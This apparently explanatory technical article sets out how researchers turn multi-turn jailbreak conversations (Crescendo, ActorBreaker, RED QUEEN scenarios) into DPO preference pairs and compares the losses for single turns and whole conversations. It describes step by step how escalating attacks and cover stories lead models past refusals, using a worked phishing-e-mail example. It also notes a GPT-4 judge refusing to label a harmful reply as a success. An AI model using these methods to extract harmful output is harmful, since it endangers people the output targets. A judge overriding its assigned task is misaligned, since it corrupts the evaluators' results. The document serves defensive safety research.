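# Building DPO Preference Pairs from Multi-Turn Adversarial Conversations for Safety Training

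## Preference pairs, DPO and attacks spread over several turns

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of two replies to the same context, one marked preferred and the other rejected, and training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers apply DPO late in training, when the model can already hold a conversation, to change how it answers. In safety training, the rejected reply can be one with harmful content and the preferred reply one that declines to produce it, as *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) defines them.

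The simplest preference pairs consist of two responses to a single message. Researchers increasingly build pairs from conversations in which a user works towards a harmful answer over several turns, because models that refuse a direct request often comply with it at the end of such a conversation.

### Multi-turn attacks

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. In a multi-turn attack, the user, often another language model, spreads a harmful goal over several turns so that the early messages do not reveal it. The standard example is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It opens with a harmless question related to the subject and escalates in small steps, each referring to what the model has just written. Russinovich et al. compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes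 a person more likely to agree to a larger one. *THRD* (2026), a paper on a defence that needs no further training, describes the common feature of such attacks as a gradual build-up of partial compliance.

Researchers measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which it gets a reply judged harmful. The judge is usually a second language model or a classifier. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to score replies from 1 to 10 and counted a score below 5 as a success for the attacker. On HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, the bare request succeeded 3.1% of the time on average over five models, and the MUSE multi-turn attack succeeded 37.8% of the time. The attack raised the success rate from 4.5% to 78.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.5% to 6.0% on Claude-3.5. Some of the gap between the bare request and the attack comes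 from extra search rather than extra turns, since the attack searches through many possible conversations while the bare request is never reworded.

A similar confound affects an older, much-cited result. In 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* reported an ASR above 70% against defences previously reported to have single-digit rates. Those earlier rates came from automated single-turn attacks, so the comparison changed both the number of turns and whether humans carried out the attacks. Models do remain vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on five sets of multi-turn attacks before any further training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed safe in 59.9% of cases on average and Qwen3-8B in 46.1%.

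Attack success rates (ASR) are comparable only when the number of attempts and the judge are the same. Russinovich and colleagues ran their automated version of Crescendo ten times per goal against GPT-4. On average, 56.2% of attempts succeeded, but for 98% of the goals at least one of the ten did. The chance of failure also grows with the number of turns in a conversation. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model that has not yet failed has at least probability *p* of failing at each turn, then the probability that it fails somewhere in *T* turns is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 10%, the probability of a failure within five turns is at least about 41%.

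Judges also make mistakes. Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, and it sometimes described a reply as completing the harmful task but refused to label it a success, giving the reason that this would break its safety rules. They added a second judge to catch these errors and checked the highest-scoring results by hand.

### Why the refusal gives way

Attacks spread over several turns work partly because of the text already in the conversation. Russinovich and colleagues tested this with a mild goal, a paragraph containing a swear word, which LLaMA-2 70B wrote at the end of a three-message conversation. They measured compliance by whether the reply began with "Sure" or "I" (as in "I cannot"). The probability of compliance was 99.9% with all three messages. It fell to 17.3% without the opening message, and to below 1% when the last message named the swear word instead of referring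 back to it. The first word of a reply is a crude proxy for compliance, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used single-turn examples to train small classifiers that tell harmful from harmless replies by the model's internal activations. They then applied the classifiers to the final, harmful reply in each of five successful Crescendo conversations, keeping the reply fixed and varying how much of the conversation preceded it. As the history grew, the classifiers tended to label fewer of the reply's tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) as harmful, usually with a sharp drop as soon as one earlier turn was included. Pasting the entire history into a single user message gave nearly the same result, so the effect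 seems to come from the history's content rather than its division into turns.

They also examined a copy of the model that other researchers had hardened with "circuit breakers", a defence that interrupts the generation of harmful text by altering the model's internal representation of it. Those researchers had reported that unseen single-turn attacks succeeded against such a model only 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of runs against the hardened copy and 64.2% against the original. The study covers one 8-billion-parameter model and its hardened copy, and Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that the classifiers may be responding to some difference between single-turn and multi-turn text other than harmfulness.

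Ma and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the reply begins. Earlier research had found that safety training is shallow, meaning that it changes a model's behaviour almost entirely in the first few tokens of its output, where the refusal begins. If the reply opens compliantly, the rest follows much as it would have without safety training. An attacker therefore only has to steer the conversation until a compliant opening is the natural continuation. This fits the swear-word experiment well, where the opening word went from one extreme to the other depending on the conversation history.

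Under either explanation, a model that has learned to refuse isolated requests may not refuse a request that follows a long, innocent conversation. One remedy is to include such conversations in the training data.

### The DPO loss

Before DPO, the usual way to train on preferences was to fit a separate reward model to human comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The policy (the language model, regarded as a rule for choosing replies) that is optimal under the penalised objective has a known formula, and solving that formula for the reward of a reply *y* in a context *h* gives

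$$r(h,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid h)}+\beta\log Z(h).$$

The normalising constant *Z(h)* takes a great deal of computation to estimate. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, the probability that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Since *Z* depends only on the context, it cancels when both replies answer the same context. This is why the two replies in a pair must share everything that comes before them. Losses that compare whole conversations need a separate justification.

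Rafailov and colleagues wrote the context as a single prompt. In a conversation the context is the prefix, meaning everything up to and including the user message that the reply answers. In the notation of Li and colleagues, with *u* for user messages and *a* for the model's replies, the prefix at turn *t* is

$$h_t=(u_1,a_1,\ldots,u_{t-1},a_{t-1},u_t),$$

and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(h_t,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid h_t)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid h_t)}\right)\right].$$

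$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The preferred reply is $y^+$ and the rejected one is $y^-$. $\pi_\theta(y\mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives reply $y$ after the prefix $h_t$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid h_t)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that DPO uses as the baseline for measuring changes. Logarithms are natural. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets how much a given change in likelihood counts. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin of the pair.

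A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*), so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. DPO sums only over the tokens of the two replies in a pair. The prefix affects those tokens' probabilities but is not a training target, so a pair drawn at turn 4 does not directly train the replies at turns 1 to 3.

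At the start of training the model and its reference are normally identical. Both logarithms are then zero, the margin is zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the preferred reply has risen by 5 against the reference model and that of the rejected reply has fallen by 8. With $\beta=0.1$ the margin is

$$0.1\times\bigl(5-(-8)\bigr)=1.3,$$

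$\sigma(1.3)$ is about 0.79, so the loss is −log 0.79, or about 0.24. A rise of 5 in log-probability makes the whole reply roughly 150 times more likely, but spread over 100 tokens, that is only about 5% per token.

With $\beta=0.5$, the same changes would give a margin of 6.5 and a loss of about 0.0015, so training would barely move the model further. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference. If a judge had mislabelled the pair and marked the harmful reply as preferred, the margin with $\beta=0.1$ would be −1.3 and the loss about 1.54, and training would push the model back towards the harmful reply. For a given $\beta$, the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, here 13, so the preferred reply can also lose probability during training, which is a known weakness of DPO.

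### A conversation in five turns

Suppose an attacker wants a fraudulent e-mail that will get a company's employees to hand over their passwords, and the model refuses when asked for one outright. In turn 1 the attacker asks how companies usually announce changes to their computer systems, and the model gives an overview. In turn 2 the attacker asks how security courses teach staff to recognise fraud, and the model summarises the usual advice. Both turns are harmless. In turn 3 the attacker asks what makes employees trust a genuine notice, which a course instructor might also ask, and the model answers. In turn 4 the attacker asks for a notice with those qualities that requests the reader's password, and the model writes it. In turn 5 the model adapts the message to one department. The replies at turns 4 and 5 are harmful. Turn 3 is a latent-risk turn, meaning that its reply is harmless alone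 but helps lead to a later harmful one.

Real attacks have much the same shape. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, used a classifier to label the attacker's messages in five-turn conversations. Successful attacks typically began with safe messages and moved gradually towards harmful ones, while failed attacks tended either to show their purpose too early or to stay harmless to the end. (Their method has the name TRACE, and so has that of Li and colleagues; the two are unrelated.)

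### Four choices

Turning such conversations into preference pairs requires choosing how to generate the conversations, which turns to draw pairs from, and where the rejected and preferred replies come from. Yan and colleagues' defence, MUSE-D, for example, takes its conversations from an automated search for successful attacks. It draws pairs from the final turn, where the model gives a harmful reply, and from earlier turns that the search marks as risky. The rejected reply is the one the attacked model gave, and the preferred reply is the same model's safer rewrite of it.

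A rollout is a complete conversation between an attacker and the target model, the model under attack that later receives the safety training. In the usual loop, as described by He and colleagues, an attacker model receives the harmful goal and the conversation so far and writes the next message, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The loop ends when the score crosses a threshold or the turns run out. Writing all the user messages in advance is simpler, but then no message can respond to what the target has just said, and Russinovich and colleagues note that multi-turn attacks depend on such responses. When the target refuses, their automated Crescendo attack deletes the refused message from the target's history and tries another, up to ten times, so a successful transcript may show no sign that the target ever refused.

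The branch turn is the turn at which the preferred and rejected replies diverge after a shared prefix. In the password conversation, the prefix for a pair at turn 4 is the first four user messages and the model's first three replies, and the rejected reply is the fraudulent notice. A pair at turn 3 would train the model to intervene before any harm, but a judge that read only the rejected reply at that turn would pass it as harmless. The method then needs other evidence of risk, such as how the conversation continued.

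The rollout itself is the obvious source for the rejected reply, because it already contains what the target said. Replies or conversations are on-policy data when the model being trained produces them in its current state. The original DPO recipe comes close to this because it samples both replies from the reference model, although Rafailov and colleagues add that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets. In a conversation, the prefix also contains the model's own replies, so it too can become outdated as the model changes. Once the model has learned to refuse at turn 4, it will rarely reach turn 5 as the old rollout recorded it, and a pair drawn from that turn trains the model on a situation it now seldom meets. Li and colleagues make the general point that the histories a model encounters change with its own behaviour, while a fixed set of training prompts does not.

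The preferred reply could be a stock refusal, a rewrite by the target model, or an answer from a stronger model. At turn 4, a stock refusal is enough. At turn 3, a stock refusal would train the model to refuse the course instructor as well as the attacker. This is over-refusal, which means refusing or needlessly restricting a harmless request. Before any multi-turn training, Ma and colleagues measured over-refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct of 10.0% on the XSTest test set and 30.0% on XSB.

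## Comparing single replies or whole conversations

The pairs described so far consist of two replies to the same prefix. A pair can also consist of two whole conversations that begin with the same message, one in which the target model stays safe throughout and one in which the attacker succeeds. These pairs are easy to label because a judge only has to decide whether the attacker got the harmful answer, not which reply led to it. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses comparisons of entire conversations to derive a value for each reply that accounts for its long-term consequences.

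### The two losses

Both losses are easier to read with a short symbol for the change in a reply's log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by $\beta$:

$$\rho_\theta(a\mid h)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid h)}.$$

For one pair of replies at turn *t*, the DPO loss from the previous section is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{turn}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\rho_\theta(y^+\mid h_t)-\rho_\theta(y^-\mid h_t)\bigr).$$

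For a pair of conversations, let the preferred one have $T^+$ turns with prefixes $h_t^+$ and model replies $a_t^+$, and the rejected one $T^-$ turns with prefixes $h_t^-$ and replies $a_t^-$. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{conv}}=-\log\sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T^+}\rho_\theta(a_t^+\mid h_t^+)-\sum_{t=1}^{T^-}\rho_\theta(a_t^-\mid h_t^-)\right).$$

Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, a paper on training models for social dialogue, trace this loss to ETO, a method for agents that act in several steps, and point out that ETO extended DPO in this way without a proof. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derive the same loss under a condition that turns out to matter a great deal for attacks. (Their printed formula has the preferred and rejected conversations the wrong way round, which anyone implementing it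 should correct.)

The sums include only the model's own replies. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of the model's replies and the attacker's messages. Given the same history, the attacker behaves the same way towards the model in training and the reference model, so the attacker's probabilities cancel in the ratio. However, training software usually receives the transcript as one long text and by default would compute the model's own probability for every token. Developers therefore mask the attacker's tokens, leaving them in the context but excluding them from the sum. Without the mask, training would also teach the model to write the attacker's messages from the preferred conversation and avoid writing those from the rejected one. For a pair of single replies, the mask does not change the loss, because both replies share the same prefix and its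 log-probability subtracts out.

Xiong and colleagues tested masking on mathematics problems, where the model could call a Python interpreter and the interpreter's output took the place of the user's messages. Across four models and two test sets, masked training always scored higher than unmasked training, by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points. They attribute the unmasked models' lower scores to cases in which badly written code produced long, garbled output that the models then learned to predict. An attacker's messages are ordinary prose, so training on them might do less damage.

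### A losing conversation in full

Suppose the attacker from the password example tries the same goal twice, with the same opening question. The first run goes as before, and the model writes the fraudulent notice at turn 4. In the second run, the attacker happens to be blunter at turn 2 and asks for an e-mail that steals passwords. The model refuses, and the attacker can't get it to comply in the remaining turns. The judge labels the second run safe, so it becomes the preferred conversation in the pair.

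The model can learn little from this pair. It already refused blunt requests, and in the second run it never received the request that had succeeded in the first. The conversations ended differently because the attacker chose a different message, but training on the pair attributes the difference to the model's replies. Such pairs are probably common in attack data, because He and colleagues found that attackers in failed attempts often reveal their purpose too early.

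The label also doesn't show which reply in the losing conversation was at fault. At the start of training, the margin is zero and the loss has the same slope, $\beta/2$, with respect to the log-probability of every reply in that conversation. With $\beta=0.1$, training pushes down the harmless summary of security advice at turn 2 with the same coefficient, 0.05, as the fraudulent notice at turn 4. The loss can fall even if the probability of the harmful reply doesn't change. If the replies at turns 1 and 2 each lost 6.5 in log-probability and nothing else changed, the margin would be 1.3 and the loss about 0.24. The worked example in the previous section gave the same values, but there the rejected reply itself had become much less likely.

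Ma, Kong and colleagues argue against whole-conversation pairs because such pairs treat error-free turns in a losing conversation as bad ones. They also observe that a winning conversation may score better because the other party behaved differently.

Some of this noise averages out over a large dataset. If an answer to the opening question is as common in safe runs as in harmful ones, training raises its probability about as often as it lowers it. The noise averages out less for the helpful answers at turns 2 and 3, because they appear more often in successful attacks than in failed ones. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to be unhelpful about security courses in general. Some caution at turn 3 may be desirable, since the reply there helps prepare the harm, but the label doesn't distinguish turn 3 from turn 2.

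### Which terms cancel

The normalising constant *Z(h)* cancels only between replies to the same prefix. Each reply in a conversation has its own prefix and therefore its own constant, so when two whole conversations are compared, only the constants at turn 1 are sure to cancel.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, try to remove the remaining constants by changing the penalty in the training objective. Ordinary DPO penalises the model for departing from the reference model in its choice of reply at each prefix. Their method, DMPO, applies the penalty to the occupancy measure instead, which is the probability that a conversation conducted by a given model reaches a particular history and that the model then gives a particular reply, with later turns discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per turn. The occupancy measure is a single distribution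 over all combinations of history and reply, so it needs only one normalising constant for all of them.

That constant still appears once per turn, so it does not cancel between conversations of different lengths. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each conversation's total by the sum of its discount weights. The unknown probabilities of the other party's messages appear in the occupancy measures of both the trained model and the reference, so they cancel in the ratio. What remains is the conversation loss with a weight on each turn:

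$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DMPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T^+}w(t,T^+)\,\rho_\theta(a_t^+\mid h_t^+)-\sum_{t=1}^{T^-}w(t,T^-)\,\rho_\theta(a_t^-\mid h_t^-)\right),$$

$$w(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^{t-1}-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma^{T}}.$$

Early turns weigh more because reaching any later turn depends on the replies before it. With five turns and $\gamma=0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. In the password conversation, the harmless overview at turn 1 would count about three times as much as the fraudulent notice at turn 4. Even as $\gamma$ approaches 1, it would count two and a half times as much.

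This weighting suited the tasks Shi and colleagues tested, which were simulated shopping, elementary science experiments and household chores. Their noisiest losing examples contained repeated actions and meaningless words. With this noisy data, DMPO scored higher than ordinary DPO in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they attribute this advantage to the lower weight on late steps. In an escalating attack, by contrast, the early turns are harmless and the harm comes at the end.

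Shi and colleagues call DMPO an approximation because no model can choose how often each history occurs. In an attack, for example, the ideal occupancy measure might require the attacker to send clumsy messages more often, which the target model cannot control. Ma, Kong and colleagues also object that the derivation applies the discount twice and divides by length without a rigorous justification. They avoid the length problem by comparing stretches with equal numbers of turns, so the constant cancels by itself. Their own loss weights all turns equally, but carrying the occupancy measure through the same steps would seem to favour early turns again, so their derivation may not be fully rigorous either.

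Xiong and colleagues keep the ordinary penalty and work backwards from the last turn. Let *V(h)* be the value of prefix *h*, meaning the score that the optimal policy can expect from there on, after subtracting the penalty for departing from the reference. Let $\rho_*$ be the quantity $\rho$ for that optimal policy. The score *u* of a whole conversation then splits into three parts:

$$u=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_*(a_t\mid h_t)+V(h_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Bigl(V(h_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(h_{t+1})\mid h_t,a_t\bigr]\Bigr).$$

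Subtracting the scores of two conversations turns the first sum into the margin of the conversation loss. *V(h₁)* depends only on the opening message, which both conversations share, so it cancels. Each term of the last sum compares the value of the position after the other party's next message with the average value over all the messages that party might have sent. These terms reflect the effect of chance in which message was sent, and they generally do not cancel.

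Suppose a safe ending scores 1 and a harmful ending 0. After the model's reply at turn 3, the attacker is equally likely to send a skilful message, which makes the expected score 0.3, or a clumsy one, which makes it 0.9. The average is 0.6, so the clumsy message adds 0.3 to the luck term and the skilful one subtracts 0.3. Two conversations with identical model replies up to that point now differ by 0.6 in expected score. The conversation loss has no term for this difference, so training updates the model as if its replies had caused it.

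The luck term is zero when the history fully determines the other party's next message. The loss is valid for the mathematics problems because a Python interpreter returns the same output whenever it runs the same code. For chats with a human or another language model, Xiong and colleagues state that the loss is biased and does not lead to the optimal policy. They suggest training a separate network to estimate *V* and correcting the margin by the estimated luck, but they leave this to future work. This correction would also remove much of DPO's simplicity.

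Most multi-turn attacks are of the biased kind because the attacker is a language model that samples its messages. Two kinds of attack would meet the condition. In one, both conversations follow the same prewritten script. In the other, the attacker model always chooses its most probable next token, so it can adapt to the target's replies, but the conversation so far fully determines its next message. In either case, the loss would be valid only for that particular attacker, and the label would still not identify which reply was at fault.

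### What single replies miss

When two replies continue the same conversation prefix, chance differences in earlier turns cannot account for any difference between them. The drawback is that the loss covers only those two replies, not the turns that follow.

At turn 3 of the password conversation, one possible reply lists the features that make a notice convincing, and another explains how employees can check a notice with the IT department before acting on it. A judge that reads only these replies and chooses the more helpful one may well prefer the list because it answers the question more directly. DPO would then train the model towards the reply that gives the attacker the material for turn 4.

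The label can still reflect a reply's later consequences, for example if someone samples continuations of the conversation after each reply and compares how they end. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the theoretical basis for this and tests how much it helps in ordinary chat. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model talk for up to five turns with a larger model playing the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's replies with those of the same model before this training.

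One version of DPO trained only on the last turn of existing conversations and won 51.6% of comparisons, averaged over the five turns. A second version trained on randomly chosen turns, judging them by the score of the completed conversation, and won 52.7%. A third trained only on the last turn, but used conversations that the current model had conducted itself, and won 53.7%. With 500 test prompts, differences of one or two points could easily be chance. These results give little reason to think that a reply's effect on later turns matters much in ordinary chat, but they don't cover attackers who deliberately postpone the harmful request.

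### Experiments with both units

*PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of single replies and whole conversations. In its environment, language models play dialogue games and a program scores the outcome. In Taboo, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other guesses it. The task was not safety, and no player was trying to make another produce harmful text.

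Horst and colleagues first trained two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to imitate successful games. They then applied two versions of DPO. For the whole-dialogue version, they matched each successful dialogue with a failed one that started from the same game and instructions, which gave 10,123 pairs. For the turn version, they matched the reply at each turn of the successful dialogues with a different reply to the same history. They report about 86,000 of these pairs in the text and 87,626 in their table of training examples.

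Their main measure multiplies the percentage of games that a model plays to the end within the rules by the average quality of play in those games:

| Model and training | New rounds of the training games | Games not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before game training | 19.4 | 24.6 |
| 8B, imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 |
| 8B, imitation, then whole-dialogue pairs | 32.3 | 19.5 |
| 8B, imitation, then turn pairs | 33.3 | 21.0 |
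| 70B, before game training | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| 70B, imitation | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| 70B, imitation, then whole-dialogue pairs | 36.9 | 45.5 |
| 70B, imitation, then turn pairs | 38.7 | 50.7 |

Turn pairs did better than whole-dialogue pairs in all four comparisons, though by less than two points in three of them. Both versions of DPO scored lower than the imitation-trained model they started from. Horst and colleagues suspect that the models overfit and became less likely to produce the preferred replies. At 8 billion parameters, only online reinforcement learning, which trains the model on games as it plays them, improved on the original model in unfamiliar games.

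The models failed in different ways, which the combined score does not show. On new rounds of the training games, the 70B model trained on whole dialogues completed only 52.4% of games within the rules, compared with 67.6% for turn pairs and 81.6% for imitation alone. In the games it completed, it had the highest quality of play, scoring 70.4, compared with 57.2 for turn pairs and 65.7 for imitation alone. However, the games it did not complete may have been harder, which would inflate its quality score.

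Horst and colleagues also ran five groups of tests unrelated to the games, including general knowledge and instruction following. The 70B model did better with turn pairs on all five, and the 8B model on three. On general knowledge, both versions stayed well below the original models, but most of that loss had already happened during imitation training.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of comparing single turns rather than whole conversations, since the turn version had more than eight times as many pairs. Its labels were also imperfect, because Horst and colleagues assumed that every turn of a successful game was good, but a player can make a bad move, correct it and still win. The same assumption would be risky in safety data, where a conversation can end safely after an earlier reply gave the attacker something useful.

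In social dialogue the order was reversed, and training on whole conversations did better than training on turn pairs. Ma, Kong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on SOTOPIA, a simulation in which two characters with private goals talk to each other and GPT-4o scores each character from 0 to 10 on how far it achieved its goal. When the model talked to a copy of itself, it scored 7.81 before preference training, 7.95 after training on turn pairs and 8.29 after training on whole conversations with the ETO loss. The order was the same with GPT-4o as the partner. These figures come from a single test run.

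The amount of data may explain the disagreement. In the social experiment, each losing conversation gave at most one turn pair, so the whole-conversation version trained on many more replies. In Playpen, a successful dialogue could give a turn pair at every turn, and the turn version had far more pairs.

Ma, Kong and colleagues' own method compares segments that are usually longer than a single reply but shorter than a whole conversation. GPT-4o picks the faulty turn in a poor conversation, and the model continues the conversation five times from just before that turn. GPT-4o then selects the turns, usually three, that earned the best new conversation its higher score, and the method compares them with the same number of turns from the old one. This raised the score to 8.56. Fixed segments of three turns gave 8.40 and segments of five gave 8.34, so including more of the conversation did not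 always help.

Stretches of unequal length did worse than equal ones. When the losing stretch was longer, with three losing turns against one winning turn or five against three, training collapsed and the model could no longer hold a conversation. Three losing turns against five winning ones scored 8.07. Attack rollouts also tend to produce a shorter losing stretch, because the attack loop stops as soon as it succeeds, while a conversation that stays safe runs to the turn limit. Cutting the safe conversation off at its first refusal could make it the shorter of the two, which is the kind of pair that made training collapse.

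## Pairs from conversations planned in advance: RED QUEEN Guard and SafeMTData

Two datasets from 2024 take their conversations from attacks that researchers planned before the target model had replied. RED QUEEN Guard contains preference pairs for DPO, while SafeMTData contains conversations that end in a refusal, with no rejected reply. SafeMTData's makers used it for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given replies. Both datasets are early attempts, and their reported scores are for models of that year.

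### A script with a blank for the goal

In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) wrote conversations in which the user attributes a harmful plan to another person, claims to want to prevent it, and finally asks for an example of such a plan to compare with the real one. In the password example, the user might be a manager who suspects an employee of preparing a fraudulent e-mail.

Llama3.1-70B wrote the scenarios. In five situations the user comes across the plot through an occupation, such as police officer, teacher or priest, and in another five through a relationship, such as being the plotter's friend or parent. Jiang and colleagues then made versions with three, four and five turns, and one that puts all the user's words into a single message. Ten situations in four versions would account for the 40 scenarios they count.

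RED QUEEN took its attack goals from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The researchers sorted the dataset's harmful questions into clusters and picked 100 representative questions in each of its 14 categories. GPT-4o reduced each question to a short phrase naming an action, and the researchers checked the phrases by hand. Inserting each of the 1,400 actions into each of the 40 scenarios gave 56,000 attacks.

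The script also contains the assistant's side of the conversation. In the police scenario, for example, an early assistant reply suggests securing the area. The target model receives the script through the last user message and writes only the final reply, so the prefix contains none of its own replies and the branch turn is always the last one.

Jiang and colleagues took 20 successful attacks from every combination of scenario and category, for a total of 11,200 preference pairs. If the 40 scenarios include the single-message versions, about a quarter of the pairs are not multi-turn, although the paper describes them all that way. The rejected reply is the harmful plan that Llama3.1-70B produced. Llama3.1-405B wrote the preferred reply, under instructions to explain why the action is illegal and to refer to the user's occupation or relationship. Its prompt also stated that the user seemed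 to have harmful intent, which the trained model has to infer from the conversation.

### What RED QUEEN Guard achieved

Jiang and colleagues trained Llama3.1 models of three sizes on these pairs. They tested them on 5,539 attacks, about a tenth of the collection, none of which appeared in training. They also ran MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to ordinary instructions with those of a GPT-4 model. All figures are percentages:

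| Model | ASR before | ASR after | MMLU-Pro before | MMLU-Pro after | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.8 | 1.2 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 37.9 | 1.3 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 50.2 | 0.1 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 32.0 | 32.1 |

The abstract gives the final ASR as below 1%, but that holds only for the largest model. The starting values for the two larger models equal their averages over the full set of multi-turn attacks, so the "before" and "after" values may not cover exactly the same attacks, though the drop is far too large for such a mismatch to explain.

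A more serious limitation is that the test attacks use the same 40 scenarios as the training pairs. A test attack can combine a scenario and an action that the model saw separately in training. Jiang and colleagues did not test the trained models on any other attack. The table shows that DPO can almost eliminate one known attack with little loss of general ability, but not that the models became harder to attack in general.

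It is also unclear how much the turns matter. Before any training, GPT-4o complied with 0.6% of direct requests, 64.7% of requests with a cover story in a single message, and 87.6% when the same story took three turns. Repeating the direct request over three turns, with a neutral assistant reply each time, succeeded in 0.9% of cases. Most of the attack's strength on GPT-4o therefore comes from the cover story. On Llama3-8B, the single message worked better than the three turns, at 36.8% against 13.4%. Single-message pairs with the same story might have given much of the same protection, but Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on such pairs alone.

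Jiang and colleagues did test a mixture for the 70B model, adding about 11,500 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, an older collection of human judgements on which of two replies is better. The ASR then fell only to 26.0%, compared with 1.3% when they trained on RED QUEEN Guard alone. They suggest that the human judgements follow no consistent standard of safety and that the aims of the two datasets conflict. The way they chose the final model may also have contributed. They kept the version with the lowest loss on part of the training data, and in the mixture roughly half of that loss would come from HH-RLHF.

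### SafeMTData: a refusal at the first harmful turn

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, planned each attack individually instead of filling in a template. Their attack, ActorBreaker (called ActorAttack in other papers), approaches a harmful goal through people, books or organisations connected with it. An attacker model chooses one of these and outlines a path from it to the goal. The model then writes up to five user messages, predicting how the target would reply.

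The real target receives the messages only after this, and from then on its own replies form the history. If it refuses a message, an optional step removes that message and sends a milder one. Averaged over five models, the plans succeeded for 72.7% of goals without this step and 81.2% with it.

To make training data, Ren and colleagues took 600 harmful instructions from the training set for the circuit-breaker defence and removed overlaps with HarmBench, their test set. They used WizardLM-2-8x22B to attack DeepSeek's chat model and kept successful conversations, aiming for three per instruction. A judge found the target's first harmful reply in each conversation, and the researchers replaced it with a refusal written by the DeepSeek model.

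The paper gives the number of conversations as 1,680 in one place and 1,000 in another. The *SafeMTData* download page on Hugging Face lists about 2,280 rows, which would fit 1,680 training conversations plus 600 attack items.

In the password conversation, this rule puts the refusal at turn 4, the first harmful turn, where the model would have written the fraudulent notice. It leaves turns 1 to 3 unchanged and drops turn 5. If the refusal came at turn 5, the notice would already be in the history, and the model would learn to refuse only after doing most of the harm. If it came at turn 3, the model would learn to over-refuse, because turn 4 is the earliest point at which a judge can justify a refusal from the reply alone.

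The rule depends on the judge's threshold for harm. Ren and colleagues scored replies from 1 to 5 and counted an attack as successful only at 5. If they used the same threshold to find the first harmful turn, a reply that scored 4 would remain in the conversation as an acceptable earlier answer. The helpful reply at turn 3, the latent-risk turn, remains whatever the threshold. Fine-tuning code that computes the loss on every assistant reply would train the model to give that turn 3 reply. DPO on a pair at turn 4 would not, because the turn 3 reply is part of the prefix.

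### What the discarded reply could add

For a conversation in SafeMTData, the supervised loss on the refusal is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid h_t).$$

Training raises the probability of the refusal, and the harmful reply becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one. To see what this leaves out, split the harmful reply into its opening *o* and the remainder *r*:

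$$\pi_\theta(y^-\mid h_t)=\pi_\theta(o\mid h_t)\,\pi_\theta(r\mid h_t,o).$$

A refusal usually starts with different words, so training on it lowers the first factor directly and affects the second only as a side effect. If the probability of a compliant opening falls from 0.8 to 0.01, the model rarely starts to comply, but when it does, it may continue much as before. This is the shallow safety training that Ma, Liu and colleagues describe.

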